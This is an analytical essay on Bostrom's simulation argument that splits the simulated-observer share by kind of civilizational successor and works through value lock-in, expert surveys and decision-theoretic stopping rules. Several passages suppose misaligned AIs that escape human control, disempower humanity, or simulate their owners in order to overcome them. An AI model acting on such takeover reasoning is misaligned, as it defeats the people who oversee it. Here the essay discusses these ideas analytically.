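A society might prevent further drift by locking in its values. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly and to build institutions that would very probably pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. Earlier societies had to pass their values down by word of mouth and in writing, which lost much of the detail. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a society with brain emulation could preserve its founders' entire minds and consult them about later decisions.

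Copying errors need not prevent this plan from working. As Bostrom notes, error-correcting codes can make them negligible, and an upload could check repeatedly that a copy was identical to the original before running it. Learning and growth are harder to control, because even a perfect copy changes once it starts having experiences. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a passage Hanson quotes in *Shulman On Superorgs*, each copy works briefly before a fresh copy from the same saved state replaces it, so no copy lives long enough for its loyalties to drift.

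Bostrom thinks that stopping drift altogether might require a static society that banned individual experiments and any reorganization, and he finds such a society undesirable. Such a ban would also come too late if the founding population already included people who cared only about multiplying, since they would gradually take over unless somebody restrained them.

Fixing values preserves whatever desires people have at the time. Many people today would like to run ancestor-simulations, so a society that fixed the values of all its members soon after the AI transition would preserve that wish for as long as its institutions lasted. If it waited until the wish had disappeared, it could prevent the wish from returning. A small group that fixed only its own values might never have had the wish. Lasting institutions would therefore support the second disjunct only if nearly every mature civilization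 fixed its values after losing the wish, or left the wish out of the values it chose to keep.

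## What a mix of successors implies for the share of observers who are simulated

Civilizations probably end with different kinds of successors. Some may lose control to misaligned AIs while others align their AI or let their values drift, and everyone these successors simulate counts toward the same total. Bostrom's formula averages over all kinds of successors, so it doesn't show how much each kind contributes or which assumptions about their values matter most.

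### Splitting the formula by successor

To separate the contributions, give each kind of successor its own terms. For kind k, let

- p_k be the share of all human-level civilizations that end with it,
- a_k the fraction of those successors that simulate human-type observers,
- N_k the average number of simulations that each of these runs, and
- h_k the average number of conscious human-type observers in one simulation, divided by the average number of people in an unsimulated history.

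The product p_k a_k N_k h_k is the number of simulated observers that successors of kind k create for every unsimulated person. Adding up these products gives R, the total number of simulated observers per unsimulated person:

R = Σ p_k a_k N_k h_k

f_sim = R / (R + 1)

The p_k add up to one because collapse with no successor counts as one of the kinds, with a_k = 0. If every simulation replays a full history of average size, every h_k is 1 and R equals f_P f_I N_I from the original formula.

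This version also avoids the mistake that Bostrom and Kulczycki found, because h_k compares each simulation with the average real history rather than with the simulators' own history. In the earlier example of a universe with only two civilizations, the average real history contains about 500,000 billion people and each of the 100 simulations contains 100 billion, so h is 0.0002. R is then 0.5 × 1 × 100 × 0.0002 = 0.01, which gives the correct share of about 1 percent.

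### How many observers a simulation contains

A successor may have no reason to simulate a complete history. A forecasting AI, for example, may need only the last decades before the AI transition and only a few conscious people. h_k therefore varies enormously when measured against a history of 100 billion people.

| Conscious people in each simulation | h_k |
|---|---|
| Everyone in a complete history | 1 |
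| The eight billion people alive around the transition | 0.08 |
| 1,000 key decision-makers | 1 in 100 million |
| One person | 1 in 100 billion |
| Nobody | 0 |

These figures are counts of people, but Thomas weights observers by time, so someone who lives in a simulation for five years counts five times as much as someone who lives there for one. By that measure, a simulation of eight billion people that lasts 20 years contains 160 billion years of experience, about 3 percent of the five trillion years in a complete history.

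The value of h_k also depends on whom we compare ourselves with. Medieval peasants are human-type observers, but anyone reading about superintelligent AI knows they are not one. Bostrom and Kulczycki's second repair counts only people in a matching position in history, and Thomas similarly considers only people whose world looks broadly like twenty-first-century Earth. If we count only people who live near the transition, whether simulated or not, a simulation of all eight billion of them has an h_k of 1. A simulation with only 1,000 conscious people still has an h_k of one in eight million.

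### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and every simulation in the example contains a full history (h_k = 1).

| Successor | p_k | a_k | N_k | Simulated observers per unsimulated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 0.4 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Society whose values have drifted | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 100 |
| All others, including collapse | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

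The ratio of simulated to unsimulated observers, R, is 4,100, so the simulated share, f_sim, is 4,100/4,101, or about 0.9998. Misaligned AIs create 98 percent of the simulated observers, although 99 in 100 misaligned AIs simulate nobody.

Misaligned AIs run most of the simulations, although they make up only two of every seven successors that run any. The other five are drifted societies, but each AI runs 100 times as many simulations as a drifted society. The fraction f_I would make drifted societies look more important because it counts successors rather than simulations. Fewer than 2 percent of civilizations end with a successor that simulates anyone, yet nearly every observer is simulated.

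If misaligned AIs were the only simulators, R would be 0.4 × 1,000,000 × a, or 400,000a. R would fall below 1, and f_sim below one half, only if a were under 2.5 in a million. f_sim would fall below 1 percent only if a were under about 2.5 in 100 million. But even if no misaligned AI ever simulated anyone, the drifted societies would keep R at 100 and f_sim at 99 percent.

The number of simulations per AI could be far below or above a million, depending on what they are for. An AI using simulated people to work out what humans value might need just a few. Turchin and colleagues guess that an early AI trying to overcome its owners might run between ten and a few thousand simulations of them. They think a benevolent AI might need trillions to make every possible hostile AI suspect that it was in a simulation.

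A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are we so good to simulate* suggested that more than one part in 100,000 of all "measure" (roughly, the weight each part of reality carries) might go to simulations for science or trade, and that perhaps half of this would resemble our position near the transition. He called the guess "very unconfident". If it is read as a share of computing power, a single planet-sized computer could run about 50 billion billion simulated people near the transition at once, even on Bostrom's highest estimate of a human brain's computing power. That is about six billion times the Earth's present population, so the example's million simulations are few by this standard.

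### Which judgments change the answer

The next table varies the example one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change to the example | R | f_sim | Simulated observers created by misaligned AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,100 | 99.98% | 98% |
| Half as many civilizations end with a misaligned AI | 2,100 | 99.95% | 95% |
| Misaligned AIs simulate only the eight billion people near the transition | 420 | 99.8% | 76% |
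| Misaligned AIs make only 1,000 people conscious in each simulation | 100 | 99% | almost none |
| Drifted societies never simulate anyone | 4,000 | 99.98% | 100% |
| Drifted societies never simulate anyone, and misaligned AIs make only 1,000 people conscious | 0.00004 | 0.004% | 100% |
| One in a million aligned civilizations runs a trillion simulations to deter hostile AIs | 28,100 | 99.996% | 14% |

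(The last row assumes that 30 percent of civilizations align their AI, and that each of these simulations contains eight billion conscious people.)

Most of these changes greatly affect who the simulators are but hardly affect f_sim, because R is a sum and stays large as long as any one of its terms is large. Each term, however, is a product, so a single tiny factor can make it negligible. The second disjunct therefore requires either a separate reason for each kind of successor or one reason that applies to all of them.

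Hanson told Horgan that he doubts he lives in a simulation because he expects posthumans to have little interest in our era. This reason covers only one kind of successor, so it has little effect by itself. In the example, it would remove the drifted societies' contribution and lower R from 4,100 to 4,000. Hanson's reason determines whether nearly everyone or almost nobody is simulated only if misaligned AIs also have little use for conscious people.

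Moral objections have the same limitation. Turchin and colleagues point out that if benevolent AIs refuse to simulate people who suffer, the remaining simulations are run by indifferent or malicious AIs. They suggest this might lower the share of observers who are simulated from 99.999 to 99.9 percent. R would then fall from about 100,000 to about 1,000, so even if benevolent AIs would otherwise have simulated 99 percent of all simulated observers, their refusal would make almost no difference to f_sim.

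Who the simulators are depends most on the assumed number of conscious people that misaligned AIs need in their models. *Our Reality* places us in the category of simulations with the most observers like us, which, with the original inputs, is the one run by misaligned AIs. If those AIs need only 1,000 conscious people in each run, the largest category becomes the simulations that drifted societies run out of curiosity or nostalgia, at least for people who aren't among the 1,000. The AIs have the same goals in both cases, but in the second they need less detail to make an accurate forecast.

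### Reasons that apply to every successor

Some considerations would lower every term together. If one of them multiplies every term by the same factor c, R in the example becomes 4,100c. f_sim then falls to one half when c is about one in 4,100, and to 1 percent when c is about one in 400,000.

Fear of being shut down, the motive that *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* proposes, might lead ethical and unethical successors alike not to run simulations. A civilization that declines to run them lowers its own risk whatever others do, so it doesn't need an agreement. The paper contrasts this with climate change and nuclear weapons, where a country that shows restraint may lose out to countries that don't.

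But in the example, fear would have to deter all but one in 400,000 of the successors that would otherwise run simulations, which is a lot to expect from a danger whose size nobody can estimate. The danger also comes mainly from simulated people who start their own simulations, and a forecasting AI that ends each run at the transition gives them no time for that. The paper grants that simulators might have strategic reasons to run simulations, such as gathering intelligence, but suggests that shorter histories without conscious beings could serve the same purposes. If so, the same AIs would have a low h_k as well as a low a_k.

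Simulated people might also count for less than biological ones. Turchin and colleagues consider the view that a mind's "measure of existence" is proportional to the energy its computation uses. They argue for it by imagining a computer sliced lengthwise into two thinner ones. If both halves still ran the same mind, the number of minds would depend on how the machine was sliced, but the total energy would not. If a simulated person needed a millionth of the energy of a biological brain, every h_k would shrink by a factor of a million, which would reduce R to 0.0041 and f_sim to 0.4 percent.

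This view would affect the answer more than almost any assumption about values, but it strangely implies that two people with identical experiences would count differently if one had a less efficient brain. Most observers could still be simulated, since successors could offset the simulations' lower energy use by running more of them. Turchin and colleagues note that a billion simulations would outweigh a millionfold difference in energy.

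Nested simulations, by contrast, raise the share of observers who are simulated. Kipping models a hierarchy in which some simulated civilizations run simulations themselves, so the number of simulated civilizations can grow exponentially from one level to the next until the computing power runs out. Extra levels barely affect f_sim when R is already in the thousands, but they matter more when R is below 1. If R is 0.5 and simulated civilizations behave just like unsimulated ones, the levels contribute 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, approaching a total of 1. The simulated share then rises from a third to nearly half.

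### Saad's estimates for our own future

Nobody has estimated all of the p_k, a_k, N_k and h_k, but Saad published some related probabilities in 2023. He thinks it about 60 percent likely that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do become feasible, he gives these probabilities:

| Outcome if such simulations become feasible | Probability |
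|---|---|
| People run them on a large scale intentionally | about 60% |
| People run them on a large scale without believing that the minds are conscious | about 40% |
| Nobody runs them on a large scale | about 25% |

The figures add up to more than 100 percent because the first two outcomes can both happen. The 25 percent includes the 5 percent for a universal ban and the 15 percent for AIs that escape human control and decline to run simulations. Saad's figures imply a 45 percent chance (60 percent of 75 percent) that somebody runs them on a large scale.

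Using that 45 percent as the fraction of civilizations that run ancestor-simulations would be a mistake. Saad calls a simulation "large-scale" if it models at least tens of thousands of interacting minds, and by his definition, running them on a large scale means running at least thousands. A thousand simulations of 10,000 people each would contain 10 million people, one ten-thousandth of an ancestor-simulation. If 45 percent of all civilizations did exactly that and no more, R would be only 0.000045 despite the high a_k, because N_k and h_k would be small, and about one observer in 22,000 would be simulated.

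Saad's simulations also don't have to recreate anyone's past. In one of his scenarios, emulated brains do most of the world's work in virtual offices. In another, people escape engineered diseases by uploading themselves into virtual worlds, and they sometimes go outside in robot bodies to maintain the computers. These people know they live in a simulation, so someone who sees no sign of one can rule out being among them.

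The 15 percent for AIs that decline is the figure most relevant to misaligned successors. We can't convert this figure directly into an a_k, because Saad doesn't say how likely he thinks a loss of control is. If that probability were 40 percent, as in the worked example, the AIs would decline in three-eighths of the cases where they took over. In the other five-eighths, somebody would run simulations with conscious minds, though it might be humans before the takeover. So a_k could be far higher than the example's 1 percent, at least for simulations in Saad's broad sense.

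### What experts expect of digital minds

The survey by Caviola and Saad addresses a more basic question, whether computers will ever have subjective experiences. Its 67 participants answered in February and March 2025. Eighteen were researchers on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, seven were professional forecasters, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academic specialists, and four claimed no specific expertise.

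| Claim about digital minds | Median probability |
|---|---|
| They are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create them at some point | 73% |
| Someone will create them by 2030 | 20% |
| Someone will create them by 2040 | 40% |
| Someone will create them by 2050 | 50% |
| Someone will create them by 2100 | 65% |

The first figure matters most to the formula. If no computer can be conscious, every h_k is zero and so is R, whatever successors want. The experts' median estimate implies only about a 10 percent chance of this. They also considered simulated brains the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, which helps the simulation argument because that argument depends on copying the structure of human brains. However, they expected the first digital mind to be built with machine learning.

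The participants disagreed about what successors would want. They suggested that a superintelligent AI might have no reason to create digital minds, but also that AIs might create them even after disempowering humanity, perhaps because they were curious about experience and wanted to have it themselves. Other possible obstacles included regulation, a deliberate decision not to create such minds, and a catastrophe before they could be created.

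The 73 percent covers any digital mind with at least a roughly human capacity for welfare, so it doesn't estimate how likely we are to simulate people like ourselves. A conscious chatbot with that capacity would count even if its life was nothing like ours. Caviola and Saad told participants to consider only minds created by civilization on Earth, and so to ignore any simulators of our universe. They also warn that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, because they recruited partly through research groups on the subject.

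### Uncertainty about the inputs

A person who doesn't know R can't just adopt f_sim as their credence that they are simulated. Suppose they think successors either behave as in the worked example (R = 4,100) or all abstain (R = 0). How confident should they be that they are simulated?

Kipping's method is to average. If w is the probability that R is 4,100, the probability of being simulated is

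w × 4,100/4,101

Even odds give his figure of just under 50 percent. If w is 1 percent, the result is just under 1 percent. A larger R would make almost no difference, because the second factor is already close to one.

Thomas, by contrast, argues that the odds of being simulated are at least as high as the *expected* ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, calculated on the assumption that one is unsimulated. If an unsimulated person should assign a 1 percent probability to R = 4,100, the expected ratio is at least 41. The odds of being simulated are then at least 41 to 1, a probability of at least about 98 percent.

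The two calculations are compatible because the 1 percent means something different in each. In one, it is the credence in R = 4,100 after supposing that you are unsimulated. Hardly anyone is unsimulated in a universe where R is 4,100, so that supposition is strong evidence that you don't live in such a universe, and it would reduce a credence of about 98 percent to 1 percent. In Kipping's calculation, the 1 percent is w, the credence before any such supposition.

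The dispute is about which of these probabilities our evidence supports. Thomas starts by supposing that we are unsimulated because we could hardly know much about real civilizations if we lived in a simulation. What we have learned about computers and human motives is evidence about base reality only if we live there. On this view, when we guess what misaligned AIs will do from the AIs we see people building, we are already supposing that we are unsimulated.

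Thomas's argument also requires that our other evidence doesn't favor our being unsimulated. He considers the objection that we know our universe is billions of years old and mostly lifeless, which would be surprising for a simulator to create when it could create only the appearance of one. He admits that the replies are "not as strong as I might wish". If this evidence were 100 times as probable for unsimulated people as for simulated ones, odds of 41 to 1 that we are simulated would drop to about 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29 percent.

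If the objection fails, small doubts about successors' values matter a great deal. Under Thomas's rule, a person could think they are probably unsimulated only if they gave the worked example a probability below one in 4,100, conditional on being unsimulated. Few arguments about what AI successors will want could justify that much confidence.

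## What the outcome on Earth would show

People may one day see what succeeds humanity, but they cannot survey the successors of other civilizations. If our own successor reaches technological maturity, it will either run ancestor-simulations or not. The second disjunct is a claim about nearly all mature civilizations, so this one case can settle it only if our successor is representative of the others.

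In his 2003 paper, Bostrom writes that if we create ancestor-simulations, this will be strong evidence against the first two disjuncts, that almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can run such simulations and that almost all mature ones have no interest in doing so. Both would be unlikely if our own civilization had survived long enough to run them and had wanted to. If our successor chooses not to run any, that is much weaker evidence in the other direction.

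### One successor as evidence about all

One hypothesis is that the second disjunct is true and only one mature successor in ten million runs ancestor-simulations. Another is that one in ten does. For this comparison, we give the two hypotheses even odds and treat our successor as a random draw from all successors.

| What our successor does | Probability if one in ten million runs simulations | Probability if one in ten does | Credence in the second disjunct afterwards |
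|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ancestor-simulations | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | 0.0001% |
| Abstains | 0.9999999 | 0.9 | 53% |

If Earth's AI successor ran ancestor-simulations, that would all but refute the second disjunct, the claim that almost no successors run them. If it abstained, the probability of the second disjunct would rise only from 50 to 53 percent, because most successors would abstain whether or not the claim is true. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one successor in ten million runs ancestor-simulations, we would need to observe about 30 million independent successors and find that all of them abstained.

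If our successor chooses not to simulate human observers, its reason could be more informative than the choice itself. It might discover that programs can't be conscious, or find a way to learn everything it wants to know about people without simulating them. Other civilizations could make the same discoveries. But if it abstained because a committee narrowly voted against simulations, or because the AI that took over happened to want something unrelated to people, other civilizations could easily have chosen differently.

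How much we can infer therefore depends on how alike we already think successors are. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they all make the same choice, with either choice equally likely. Otherwise each decides independently, and one in ten runs simulations. An abstention on Earth then raises the probability of the second disjunct only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. If the chance that they all choose alike is 90 percent, the same abstention raises it from 45 to 83 percent. Our successor's choice can show which choice successors converge on if they do converge, but most of the evidence that they converge has to come from elsewhere.

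### The cosmic host

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect likeness in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. The *cosmic host* is his term for whatever entities' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence, which might be galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations. Its members might follow shared *cosmic norms*, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions, though he allows that they might work against each other.

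Bostrom does not discuss whether cosmic norms would permit simulating people, but one of his grounds for believing in a host is that we may live in a simulation. If we do, at least one simulator exists and belongs to the host, so the host's norms evidently have not stopped everyone from simulating people like us. A universal ban is possible only if we are not simulated and the host exists for some other reason.

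*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* also considers the idea that the motives of any superintelligence we build would come from the same distribution as those of the cosmic host's existing members. Bostrom raises this to ask whether building one would be fair to those members, and he thinks the reasoning is shaky. Some members may not come from humanlike civilizations, and the superintelligences that humanlike civilizations build may have unusual values. Both doubts also apply to treating our successor as a sample of the members' motives.

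*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) objects that the idea needs better grounding for its assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens would be rational and inclined to expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. Reasoning from our successor to all the others requires similar assumptions.

### Whether wiser minds would agree

Some people have believed that all sufficiently enlightened minds arrive at the same preferences. If they are right, and our successor is enlightened, its attitude to simulating people would be a good guide to the attitudes of other enlightened successors.

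The agreed view could still lead to simulated humans or to none. Enlightened minds might conclude, with Pearce, that nobody should recreate a history full of suffering. They might instead share the common human opinion that it is good for a human race to exist, and welcome more human races. Or they might want as much happiness as possible, and so fill their computers with blissful minds that have little in common with us. The first and third views support the second disjunct, and the second view counts against it.

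Agreement that ancestor-simulations are a poor use of resources would not be enough to prevent them. Bostrom suggests that cosmic norms may let each member use a portion of its resources for its own purposes. A planet-sized computer can run a million ancestor-simulations in a second, so any such allowance would be enough for a minority that wanted to run them. The shared values would have to include a ban that also applied to private allowances.

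### Whether AIs go wrong in the same way

Misaligned AIs could have an unlimited variety of goals, but Bostrom notes that the failures that actually happen might nearly all be misaligned in the same direction, even across civilizations. He argues that nobody understands the mechanisms well enough to rule this out, though he doesn't claim it is likely.

Whether a shared direction in AI values would favor simulating people depends on what that direction is. Suppose AIs tend to end up wanting reward because their makers train them with rewards. Bostrom notes that "I want high reward" is the same goal only in form, since each AI wants the reward for itself. These AIs would still be rivals, but each could work out what the others wanted by looking at its own goal. They would then have much less reason to simulate other civilizations to predict the AIs those civilizations build, so this shared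 direction would favor the second disjunct.

An AI would first have to find out that the other AIs were like it. If it did so by simulating a few thousand civilizations with conscious inhabitants, and many AIs did the same, simulated people could outnumber unsimulated ones before any AI learned that the simulations were unnecessary.

Alternatively, AIs might go wrong by absorbing distorted versions of their makers' desires, for instance by learning from their makers' writing. An AI built by humans might then want human lives to oversee or preserve, while one built by very different aliens would want alien lives. Successors of humanlike species would therefore tend to simulate human-type observers. If a misaligned AI on Earth did so, we should expect other AIs with humanlike makers to do the same.

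Even if failures to align AI all tend in the same direction, that is not evidence about the civilizations that succeed. If one civilization in a thousand aligned its AI and then ran simulations, the second disjunct could be false even if every misaligned AI ran none.

### Norms among civilizations that model each other

Civilizations with different values might still follow the same rules. Bostrom suggests that members of the cosmic host could coordinate without meeting, if each predicts what the others would do and adjusts its own choices to fit. *What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes this process from contact and from bargaining over influence, and argues that the three produce different kinds of norms. Civilizations that reached their norms by different processes might therefore have different rules about simulations.

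A ban would need the support of successors that have no moral objection to simulating people. According to Bostrom, superintelligences can be expected to follow cosmic norms when the reasons are prudential, but they may follow norms for moral reasons only if they already have moral motives. A misaligned optimizer would therefore obey a ban only if it expected to lose more by breaking it than it would gain from the simulations. For example, it might expect others to predict its conduct and refuse to trade with it.

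The same kind of prudence could produce a rule that permits simulations. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin argue that an AI that might be simulated should treat the people it simulates well, because whoever runs its reality may be judging it. Such a rule would improve simulated lives without reducing their number.

Enforcing the norms could also require simulations. Bostrom describes how a host might influence places it can't reach. It predicts what someone there will do, then rewards or penalizes that behavior by changing something the person cares about that is within its control. To do this with humans, it needs models of them. If crude models are good enough, the modeling brings no one into existence. If the models must be detailed, a host that wanted humans to follow its norms would have a reason to simulate them, whatever else it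 valued.

### What suffering implies about a simulator

People also reason in the opposite direction, from what our world is like to the values of whoever might be simulating it. In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin see the suffering around us as a sign of an indifferent AI that wants to forecast its rivals. Matolcsi thinks human-aligned civilizations have at least as good a reason to simulate this period, since some of them would want to change how AI takeovers end.

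Bayes' rule shows when suffering can decide between these accounts. Let M be the hypothesis that a misaligned AI is simulating us, A the hypothesis that an aligned civilization is, and E our observation of a world with this much suffering. Then

P(M | E) / P(A | E) = [P(M) / P(A)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | A)]

The first ratio on the right gives the odds before we consider the suffering. It should depend on how many conscious people in our position each kind of simulator creates. The second compares how likely those people are to see a world like ours.

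If both simulators replay the same history faithfully, their inhabitants experience the same wars and diseases. The second ratio is then 1, and observing suffering doesn't change the odds. Suffering is evidence for one hypothesis over the other only if the simulators would produce different histories. If the aligned civilization removed the worst suffering from nine in ten of its simulations and the AI removed it from none, the ratio would be 10, and observing that suffering would change even odds to 10 to 1 in favor of the AI, or a probability of about 91 percent.

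Matolcsi's simulators have a reason to include suffering, because an AI that found itself in a history with too little of it might guess that someone had arranged it. But they would prefer that the people in that history have no experiences, which affects the first ratio. Suppose both kinds of simulator run equally many simulations of eight billion apparent people, but the aligned civilization makes only one in 1,000 of them conscious. A conscious person should then favor the AI as their simulator by 1,000 to 1, even if they have never suffered.

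Other people's suffering is also less certain evidence than one's own. In the discussion of *Our Reality*, a commenter with chronic pain wrote that he was as confident of his suffering as of his own consciousness. Another apologized but replied that he could not simply accept this, because the post left open the possibility that many apparent people might not be conscious. This second commenter was fairly content most of the time and had only memories of suffering as evidence.

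Our position in history has the same weakness as evidence, because both simulators are interested in the years around the AI transition. Their simulations would differ later, since the forecasting AI stops once it knows what kind of superintelligence the inhabitants build, while the aligned civilization has to run its simulation long enough to see whether the new AI spares them. People still alive a year after a takeover could therefore rule out a forecaster that always stops at the takeover. They would still have to decide whether an aligned civilization was simulating them or they weren't in a simulation at all.

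According to Bostrom, the best way to learn how simulators have set up our world is to study it empirically. We can learn what they did this way, but quite different motives could explain it. He adds that we will be able to infer more from the simulation hypothesis once we learn more about posthuman motives, perhaps by becoming posthuman ourselves. If a misaligned AI succeeded us on Earth and simulated conscious people to predict its rivals, that would raise the first ratio in the formula, provided that simulators tend to come from civilizations like ours.

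### If the simulation stops first

Simulated people may never see how their transition turns out. In an appendix to *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom considers simulations that run until a fixed calendar year or until somebody builds superintelligence. His 2003 paper suggests that simulators might stop slightly later, when the inhabitants are about to become posthuman, because simulating even one posthuman civilization could take too much computation.

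| When the simulation stops | What its inhabitants can learn about their successor |
|---|---|
| When they build a superintelligence | Almost nothing |
| When they are about to become posthuman | Perhaps who controls the future, but not what it does with mature technology |
| When they start their own ancestor-simulations | That it has abstained so far |
| In a fixed calendar year | Whatever happens before then |

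According to Greene, the load from nested simulations gives simulators a reason to choose the third rule. The program might otherwise never finish, and programmers today usually terminate such programs.

Simulators could instead alter the program so that the simulated computers fail or the inhabitants lose their desire to run simulations. Greene doubts that researchers would do this, since interfering with physics or psychology would make the simulation useless for studying history. But simulators with other purposes might not care. Their inhabitants would then see a civilization mature and lose interest in its ancestors for no apparent reason, as the second disjunct predicts, even though the simulators who caused this were still interested in theirs.

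Stopping rules also bias what people see. Suppose 1,000 real civilizations mature, half of them run ten ancestor-simulations each, and simulated civilizations behave just like real ones. The simulators stop any run whose inhabitants start simulations of their own. Half of the 5,000 simulated civilizations do so and are stopped, which leaves 2,500 whose successors abstained. Together with the 1,000 real ones, 3,500 civilizations can look back on what their successors did. Of these, 3,000, or 86 percent, see that their successors abstained, even though only half of all successors abstain.

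If simulators tend to end their simulations before the inhabitants become posthuman, Bostrom thinks our best hope is that the second disjunct is true. Humanity could then become posthuman without the risk of simulators shutting it down.

Physicists led by Martin Savage have proposed an experiment to test whether we are simulated. It would look at high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a simulation. Greene compares this to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. A normal result would be only very weak evidence that we are unsimulated, because a good simulation would produce it too. An abnormal result could make our history diverge so far from the one the simulators are studying that they end the run.

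### Whether running simulations would show that we are simulated

Bostrom also argues that if we ran ancestor-simulations, that would be strong evidence against the first two disjuncts, so we would have to conclude that the third is true and that we are simulated ourselves. Greene agrees, and thinks people have the most reason to believe they are simulated when they are about to switch on simulations of their own.

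Thomas disputes this. He imagines finding a secret laboratory that is running quadrillions of simulated worlds. The discovery multiplies the odds that you are simulated by

P(discovery | you are simulated) / P(discovery | you are unsimulated)

so it raises the odds only if simulated people are more likely to make it than unsimulated people are. Following the philosopher Peter Lewis, Thomas argues that they may well be less likely to, because most simulated worlds probably contain few simulations. His illustration is a base reality that runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs another 100. Of the 10,101 worlds, 99 percent contain no simulations.

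Even in this example, somebody who finds simulations in their own world is probably simulated. The odds of being simulated are 10,100 to 1 before the discovery. Only 101 worlds run simulations, and 100 of these are simulated, so the odds afterwards are 100 to 1. If base reality instead runs 10,000 worlds and stops each one before its inhabitants can run simulations, the odds start at 10,000 to 1 and the discovery reduces them to zero.

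What we should conclude about ourselves depends on how far simulated histories run. If most of them continue until their inhabitants run simulations of their own, Bostrom's inference is sound. If simulators stop them earlier, a civilization that runs ancestor-simulations can infer that it is in base reality, even though nearly all observers with human-type experiences may be simulated. Either way, someone in base reality runs ancestor-simulations, which is evidence against the second disjunct.

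### Abstaining out of fear

The risk of termination might itself make successors alike. Greene illustrates this with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate her own past millions of times. The program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Greene asks whether Margaret should run the program.

Greene values running the program at 1 if she is in base reality and at −1 if she is simulated, since it would then kill her. Abstaining is worth 0 either way. Let q be the probability that she is in base reality, given that she runs the program. The expected value of running it is

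q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is negative if q is less than one half. If Margaret runs the program for reasons that would also persuade the Margaret in base reality, there are millions of simulated Margarets and q is tiny. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for, therefore tells her to abstain.

Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act would cause, has more trouble with the case. The more confident Margaret is that she will run the program, the more likely it is that running it would kill her. As she becomes confident that she won't, the danger falls and running it looks attractive again. On some versions of the theory, she never reaches a stable answer.

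If Margaret expects to abstain for reasons that apply equally in base reality, she can infer that the Margaret there also abstains, and therefore that she herself is not in one of these simulations. Her choice is excellent evidence about what everyone who reasons as she does will choose. The earlier calculation made one abstention look nearly worthless because it treated successors' choices as independent, which they are not in this case.

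Greene thinks this should be our starting point for the real world. We can't be sure that simulators would stop us, but scientists would not accept even a small risk of an experiment destroying the world. He suggests that a risk of 0.001 percent might have been enough to stop research at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, unless the rewards were extreme. If every successor were this cautious, and could control everyone under it, the second disjunct would be true.

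One objection is that simulation technology may become so cheap that reckless individuals can use it. Greene replies that the same is true of nuclear weapons and destructive nanobots. Either civilizations fail to control such technologies and tend to die out, which makes the first disjunct true, or the survivors learn to restrain individuals. This reply works only if civilizations consider ancestor-simulations equally dangerous, since otherwise they might control nanobots but leave simulations unrestricted.

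The argument also assumes that the agent loses something when its simulation ends. Margaret does, because she wants to live. But a misaligned AI that values only paperclips made in base reality would lose nothing, because it could not make any of those in a simulation. The −1 becomes 0, so the expected value of running simulations becomes q, which is positive however small it is. Such an AI would run any simulations that were useful to it in base reality. If a successor on Earth abstained out of fear, that would not be evidence that this kind of AI would abstain.
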